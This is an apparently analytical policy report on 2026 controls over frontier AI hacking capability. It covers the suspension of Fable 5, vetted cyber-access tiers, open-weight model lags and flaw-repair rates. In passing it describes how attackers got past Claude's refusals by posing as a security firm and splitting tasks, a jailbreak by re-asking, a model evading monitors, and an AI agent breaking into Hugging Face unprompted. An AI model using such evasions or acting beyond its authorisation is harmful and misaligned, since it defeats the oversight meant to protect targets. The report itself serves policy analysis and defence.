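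The threshold of 10²⁶ refers to the number of arithmetic steps used to train the model. Like limits on key length or flight time, it is easy to check but becomes outdated, in this case because developers learn to train better models with less computation. It also doesn't measure what a model can do.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main obligations took effect, saying it had "stifled American innovation". The Bureau promised a replacement, according to the law firm WilmerHale, but had not issued one when Fable appeared. The control list therefore had no working entry for a model like Fable, which helps explain why the government used a letter instead.

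The old rule would not have solved the problem of June 2026, however, because it governed the transfer of weights, and Fable's weights never left Anthropic's control. A customer in Paris could have kept sending requests. The rule would have been more useful against a developer that wanted to install its model in a foreign data centre. It was also better than the letter in one respect, because companies could check beforehand whether it applied to them.

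### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Supporters of the order argued that Fable's safeguards had failed and that the capability behind them was exceptionally dangerous. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. The official who spoke to *Axios* said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, perhaps in a few weeks.

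Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse such models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that the government worried the group might copy it. The report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says that officials never raised the matter. The public evidence that officials feared Chinese access is therefore stronger than the evidence that it occurred.

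Hoefer explains that the dispute involves two approaches to restricting models. A government can restrict models that can do something dangerous, or only those that add to the risk from tools adversaries already have. The second approach produces fewer controls. The argument for the first is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's position persuasive for a similar reason, arguing that officials who fear a leak should stop it first and settle the technical argument later.

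That reasoning is stronger for a downloadable file than for a service. Anthropic could withdraw Fable at any moment, as it showed, but it could not undo attacks already carried out or recall copies already trained on Fable's answers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the bypass was narrow, that it had revealed only known, minor flaws, and that other public models could find the same ones. The company says the government gave it only verbal evidence. It adds that no developer can promise perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported tests in which several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, matched what Fable had done in Amazon's report.

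Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted to put the product back on sale. But it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its independent assessments of such models at this office. If Anthropic has reported the office's view fairly, the department's testers were less alarmed than the department appeared in its letter.

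The Chinese model on the list matters for export control because an American rival such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would not count as foreign availability. Yet the tests compared only the particular results in Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the distinctive skill of Mythos is combining several flaws into a working attack without human help, and saw no sign that an open model could yet do this. Anthropic was probably right that the known bypass gave attackers little. A wider bypass could have given them much more, as the government argued, but nobody had found one.

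The legal tool was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the letter did not restrict him. He lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The order also took Mythos from the people who were using it to find and repair flaws. They may have been able to fall back on its predecessor, Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

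Some critics saw a political motive. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But within two weeks OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

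The clearest security gain was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic could have trained it while Fable stayed online, although the government's supporters would reply that the company had declined to act until forced. The order seems to have gained the government cooperation more than time, since there is little evidence that the 18 days prevented much harm (*h* in the inequality for judging a control) or that defenders used them to repair much (*P*).

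### Allies, customers and Chinese suppliers

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, and the order took that away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, but Chatham House expects the scheme to deepen other countries' fear of being left out.

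Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou, even though the American signal was free. The comparison explains why the allies kept complaining after Washington lifted the order. They were worried because they had found out that Washington could cut them off, and it still could.

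AI differs in that few countries can afford to build their own substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and think that most countries can control how they run and use AI but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. A country that distrusts American services will therefore probably turn to a model it can download, and Kahn writes that the best of these are all Chinese. Critics claim for this reason that the order helped Chinese suppliers. The Peterson Institute, an economic think tank in Washington, published an article with a title warning that ad hoc controls "could help China".

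There is good evidence that customers became nervous. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and usually had no contractual remedy. Kahn reports that European customers in particular wanted a fallback, and that many more American companies were talking about open models. But these companies may not have switched, and nobody seems to have published figures on customers who left Anthropic for good because of the order.

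Few customers are likely to have switched. The interruption was short, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on it. By contrast, German banks turned to Brokat in the 1990s after export rules had denied them strong American encryption for years. Chinese models also carry risks, including damage to a company's reputation and a possible US ban. It is more likely that cautious customers now pay for a second supplier. This raises their costs and benefits Anthropic's competitors, but it would not show up as a lost account.

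### Review before release

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before their release. It asks developers to give the government access up to 30 days in advance and to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. Lobbyists reportedly got the period cut from 90 days. The scheme is voluntary and explicitly avoids licensing, which Sacks had opposed on the grounds that it would benefit the largest companies.

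The letter to Anthropic made cooperation with the government less voluntary for other developers. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models' spread. Kahn says the result is a licensing regime, although officials deny it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process for the restricted GPT-5.6 launch was not quite what his company considered optimal.

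At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the Bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this power to come from a statute with clear, public standards. Later in July, after the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

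The administration continued to prefer agreements. On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

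Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
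- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others.

A power to block a dangerous model would suit the risk better than an export rule, because it could apply regardless of the user's nationality. Developers would also know which authority to deal with before launch. The difficulty is speed, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic took about two months to go from the restricted Mythos Preview to a public model of the same class.

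## Vetted access to AI agents that can hack

The June 2026 order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including defenders'. Vetted access instead limits one capability to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, and leaves the rest of the model on sale. By October 2026, the models Anthropic and OpenAI sold to the public refused most hacking work, while approved security teams could use the same or similar models with fewer restrictions.

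### Layers of restriction

In the first layer, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for a program that steals passwords. Refusals stop most casual misuse, but a user can sometimes get around them with a jailbreak, for example by presenting an attack as a classroom exercise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's new model, refused 91.5 percent of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 percent still got through, and a patient attacker can try more than once.

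Filters on requests and answers, such as Fable's classifiers, form a second layer. The developer can improve a classifier without retraining the model, and can turn the classifier off for individual customers.

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss a pattern across several, so providers also monitor accounts. A request to list the machines on a network means little by itself, but the same request about thirty companies is suspicious. OpenAI looks across conversations for accounts it considers high-risk, and Astra refuses them a wider range of requests. Finally, providers can check customers' identities, which makes it harder for someone they have banned to return under a new email address.

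All of these layers except the trained refusals run on the provider's computers, so users cannot remove them as Russian programmers removed DJI's drone limits.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through ordinary accounts to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks, few of which looked alarming on their own. They also told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a defensive test.

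Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data, while people stepped in at a handful of decision points. The attackers succeeded against only a few targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days tracing it, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify its claims.

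Claude's refusals failed because the attackers lied about who they were and why they were asking, and a model cannot verify either from the text of a request. Monitoring caught the attackers only after some of the break-ins. Identity checks address the lying directly, and both companies made them central to their schemes in 2026.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not sell to the public. The company said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers, perhaps careless ones, would soon have something similar. It wanted to give defenders a head start. The first partners were about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and Anthropic added about 150 more on June 2 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

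In that announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for a wider release. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. Either the classifiers had been nearly ready, or Anthropic's standard for release was more flexible than the announcement implied.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme, which had given vetted teams looser filters on its less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the result, a single programme with three tiers. The company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out who can join:

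- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious programs and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit writing and penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, and they must run background checks and show evidence of past work or professional certificates. Each can have up to 75 users.
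- **Specialized Access** is for organisations authorised to attack critical systems as a test, such as power grids and transfers between banks. Each can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. Members of Glasswing move into this tier.

Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

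The lower two tiers differ greatly in practice. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on the model Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users outside the programme, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Approval for this middle tier therefore restores essentially the whole capability, at least on these tasks, and after that Anthropic relies on monitoring and on having chosen the right customers.

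Anthropic normally keeps members' data, and its staff can review conversations that the automatic systems flag. However, organisations already exempt from data retention can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. This leaves a gap in the records, probably for large customers.

Anthropic says it may also turn away organisations if it cannot confirm who they are or fears that a foreign government could force them to share their access. It is more cautious about companies that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. Independent researchers whose work requires writing exploits cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record.

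Approved companies also face limits. A security firm needs separate permission to use the models for its clients, and it cannot yet sell a product that lets customers give the less restricted model their own instructions. Anthropic has its own security product, Claude Security, so it is setting terms for some of its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues more broadly that access to models now affects which security companies succeed, and that AI companies help decide who gets that access.

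### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the usual filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepts individuals in both tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. Since September 1, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in.

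OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5 percent of the requests with the filters and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, which removes them. The difference was small because the model's training still made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, carried out 95.0 percent. In Anthropic's test, the approved red teams got everything back on a general model, whereas OpenAI had to train a different model.

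The more willing GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing useful reports about them. A defender who mostly looks for bugs in her own company's code may therefore lose little by staying in the lower tier.

Astra needed stricter limits. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In tests, Astra found a way to run commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development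 and its release. It announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model two days later.

The standard version of Astra refuses advanced tasks, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates a flaw), according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. OpenAI also monitors every outside use in which Astra operates tools, both for misuse by the customer and for unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer with no malicious user involved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to, so monitoring is not a complete safeguard either.

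| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations with offensive testing teams | Exploit writing, authorised break-ins |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Highest-risk testing |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models without the usual filters |
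| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Security models that rarely refuse |

The companies also differ in how they deal with governments. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine in September to protect civilian infrastructure, and supplies NATO, whose monthly use has reached 300 billion tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes), according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. A contractor with mainly military customers might therefore do better with OpenAI. For poorer defenders, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services. For a small hospital or water company, cost may matter as much as eligibility.

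### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October by scanning open-source software. Anthropic has rated more than 33,000 of these high or critical severity. Only some partners answered Anthropic's survey, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times greater.

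The number of publicly recorded fixes is much smaller. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck studied the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 2 the ledger's total had reached 37,966 findings, but it gave details of only 7,349. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of flaws at 5,276 after subtracting duplicates and withdrawn reports. The ledger listed 217 of these, or about 4 percent, as fixed. In the eight weeks before November 2, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

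Glasswing's partners may have fixed more than 217 flaws. The ledger appears to cover only open-source software, while most of the 129,000 flaws are probably in the partners' own code. It also seems to miss some fixes, since Garrity found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public vulnerability records, which vendors usually publish once a fix is ready. Companies that control their own code can fix flaws faster. CyberScoop reported in June that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, which ran on a publicly available model.

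Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and doubts that the others were very dangerous. That may be so, but we would also expect a low number if defenders found and fixed the flaws first.

His evidence about the burden on volunteers is harder to answer. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, and launched a scanner whose results maintainers check themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Flaws may be unusually hard to find in curl because so many people have already searched it.

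In May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that checking, reporting and patching flaws was now the slow part of the work. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough. Finding more flaws adds little to *P*, the value of the defences built during the lag, if nobody has time to fix them.

### Defenders whom the filters block

Neither company seems to have published how many people it has approved or how much legitimate work it blocks. Anthropic's figure for Fable, fewer than 5 percent of sessions, covers all users. Most of them never do security work, so the filters could block nearly everything a security specialist asks and the figure could still be under 5 percent.

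Individual reports suggest something like this happened. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable passed his routine incident response and forensics work to an older model. AppSec Santa (2026), a practitioner's newsletter, describes asking Claude Code to help explain malware that was stealing login tokens from Claude Code's users. Claude refused and linked to the application form for the verification programme. Both are single cases from early versions, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

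Vetting reduces this burden but doesn't remove it. Red Team applications are meant to take two weeks but were taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants. Interruptions matter more in security than in most work because a team that discovers an intruder on a Friday night cannot wait two days for approval.

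### The 2013 control on "intrusion software"

Governments have tried before to separate dangerous hacking tools from useful ones. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which sets the common control lists for drones, added entries on "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies such as Gamma, which sold the spyware FinFisher, and Italy's Hacking Team from supplying governments that spied on journalists and dissidents.

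By definition, intrusion software was designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The entries controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so a victim could carry an infected laptop across a border.

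That last category caused the most trouble. Almost any exploit changes how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions, so an explanation of how to write one could count as controlled technology. The control bore most heavily on the most responsible way of reporting a flaw, which is to tell the company privately and wait for a patch. Under the new wording, a researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a German company's product might need a licence to send the company such an explanation. If she posted it online, where criminals could read it, the exemption for published information would probably cover her.

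The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version in May 2015. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, and the Bureau would have refused them by default for products that included unknown flaws. Security companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them hostile. Multinational firms feared that they would need a licence to discuss an attack with their own staff abroad. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty under Japan's rules. The Bureau shelved its proposal, and the American government went back to the other members to renegotiate.

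In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed its controls on intrusion software. They removed the licence requirement for technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and limited the entry on operating intrusion software to tools for commanding and controlling it. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, and it took effect the following March. A licence exception allows most exports to most countries, but exporters still need a licence for government customers, and many private ones, in countries such as China and Russia. The exception also does not apply if exporters know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

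The control had some use. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The control could apply to such a company because the product came with installation, training and a government contract, which distinguish a spyware dealer from a researcher much better than the code does.

The same difficulty explains why filters on AI agents block so many defenders. To learn whether a flaw is serious, a defender has to write an exploit for it, and then run the exploit again to check that the patch works. An attacker takes the same steps on somebody else's computer. The attack is wrong because the attacker lacks permission, but a filter cannot tell from the code who has permission, and cannot reliably tell from the request. Both the 2021 rule and the vetted tiers therefore shifted the test from what a tool does to who will use it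 and with whose consent.

A provider can enforce that distinction better than an export office, because it can watch how customers use their access and end it the same day. But it still has to trust much of what customers tell it. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test, and it can't practically check with the owner every time. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and one client reference or redacted document from its past work. An intelligence service as good at running front companies as Ukraine's could probably meet these requirements. It would then have to attack its targets through an account that Anthropic was monitoring, so it might use another model instead.

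## Open-weight models and how long restrictions hold

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse a hacker access to their own models, but not to an open-weight model he has downloaded. Restricting a closed model therefore protects people from him only until an open-weight model can do the same work. The protection ends sooner if he jailbreaks the closed model or gets access to it under a false name.

### The British measurements of July 2026

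The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that scored about the same and counted the months between their releases.

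The first test used 70 narrow tasks that each needed a particular skill, such as taking a compiled program apart or attacking a website. A technical person with little security training could do eighteen of them, while eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

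The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking in its own time.

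AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally led it to refuse a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

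AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. However, the tests used only a few simulated networks, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that marked unusually large advances in April.

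Opus 4.6 was on general sale, so anyone could have tried to misuse it. The study therefore measured how far ahead the best laboratories were, rather than the effect of a restriction.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The next strong open-weight model arrived within weeks. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released the weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

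One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and tries to exploit it in stages, up to arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 reached the last stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20.

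The gap was narrower on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is probably less than halfway through the work. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

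One success in ten attempts is too few to establish the success rate, but if the rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Against a real company, however, the failed attempts might alert somebody.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are on in the versions customers get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a closed model in July therefore faced a smaller gap than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's overall rating is also uncertain because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the testers to a small selection of tests.

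The security firm Irregular tested Kimi K3 by running its own copy of the model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in a suite of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so early in 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires original research on real targets.

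### Tests from October to December

By autumn, GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model that was best at hacking. Barry compares it with closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

On December 8 AISI answered the question it had left open in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of these networks has real-time antivirus software on every machine, and puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

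Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on June 9 for a small vetted group, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, just under five months later. Moonshot had sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since October, so customers outside Anthropic's vetted group could use it before the weights were published. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

Meanwhile, the best closed models had improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. A restriction that covers each new model in turn can therefore keep attackers several months behind for as long as the closed models keep improving, but it can keep any particular skill from them only for those several months.

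Lags in general ability vary more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of overall performance and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

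| Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new networks | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general ability | 2 months |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka, general ability | Almost 6 months |
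| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Digital Watch, general ability | 8 months |

The choice of test can thus change the estimated lag from two months to eight. It is also unclear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. V4-Pro lagged less in hacking, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged less in general ability. The estimates for hacking alone are fairly consistent, at 4 to 7 months.

### An illustration of what a lag is worth

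The value of those months depends on how quickly defenders repair their software. The earlier example of 1,000 flaws, half of them fixed every three months, can be put more generally. If defenders eliminate half of the remaining flaws every *m* months, the share still open after a lag of *L* months is

2^(−*L*/*m*).

The repair times in this table are invented, but the lags are AISI's.

| Stock of flaws halves every | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
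|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

Within the range considered here, faster repair helps more than a longer lag. With a four-month lag, moving from the slow repair rate to the fast one cuts the share left unrepaired from 79 to 40 percent. Extending the lag to seven months at the slow rate cuts it only to 67 percent.

The formula makes several generous assumptions:

- Defenders have access from the first day and keep up the same pace.
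- Attackers can find none of the flaws before the lag ends.
- All the flaws are equally dangerous.
- A flaw counts as fixed only when users have installed the fix.
- Programmers add no new flaws.

Dropping the last assumption leaves noticeably more flaws. A stock of 1,000 flaws that halves every 12 months falls to about 670 after seven months, but only to about 780 if programmers also add 20 flaws a month.

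Real software also includes both well-maintained and neglected programs. If half of the flaws are in programs with the fast repair rate and half are in programs with the slow one, 43 percent remain after seven months, and more than three-quarters of those are in the slow half. A lag therefore helps users of a well-staffed browser more than users of an old program maintained by one volunteer.

Nobody knows the true repair rate. The public ledger of Anthropic's findings listed about 4 percent as fixed after seven months, which would mean a halving time of nearly ten years if all the flaws had been listed from the start. That estimate is much too pessimistic, because Anthropic kept adding flaws to the ledger and some fixes are missing from it, but the ledger does not support the three-month figure.

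In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that opportunistic criminals do well enough by exploiting flaws that have been known for years. By mid-September he had seen no increase in attacks on unknown flaws, although Google's count for August had doubled. If he is right about these criminals, keeping the newest models from them prevents less harm than the tests suggest.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

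On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place.

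By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Defenders therefore seem to have had the early advantage, though five days is a short time and a careful intruder would have tried to avoid notice.

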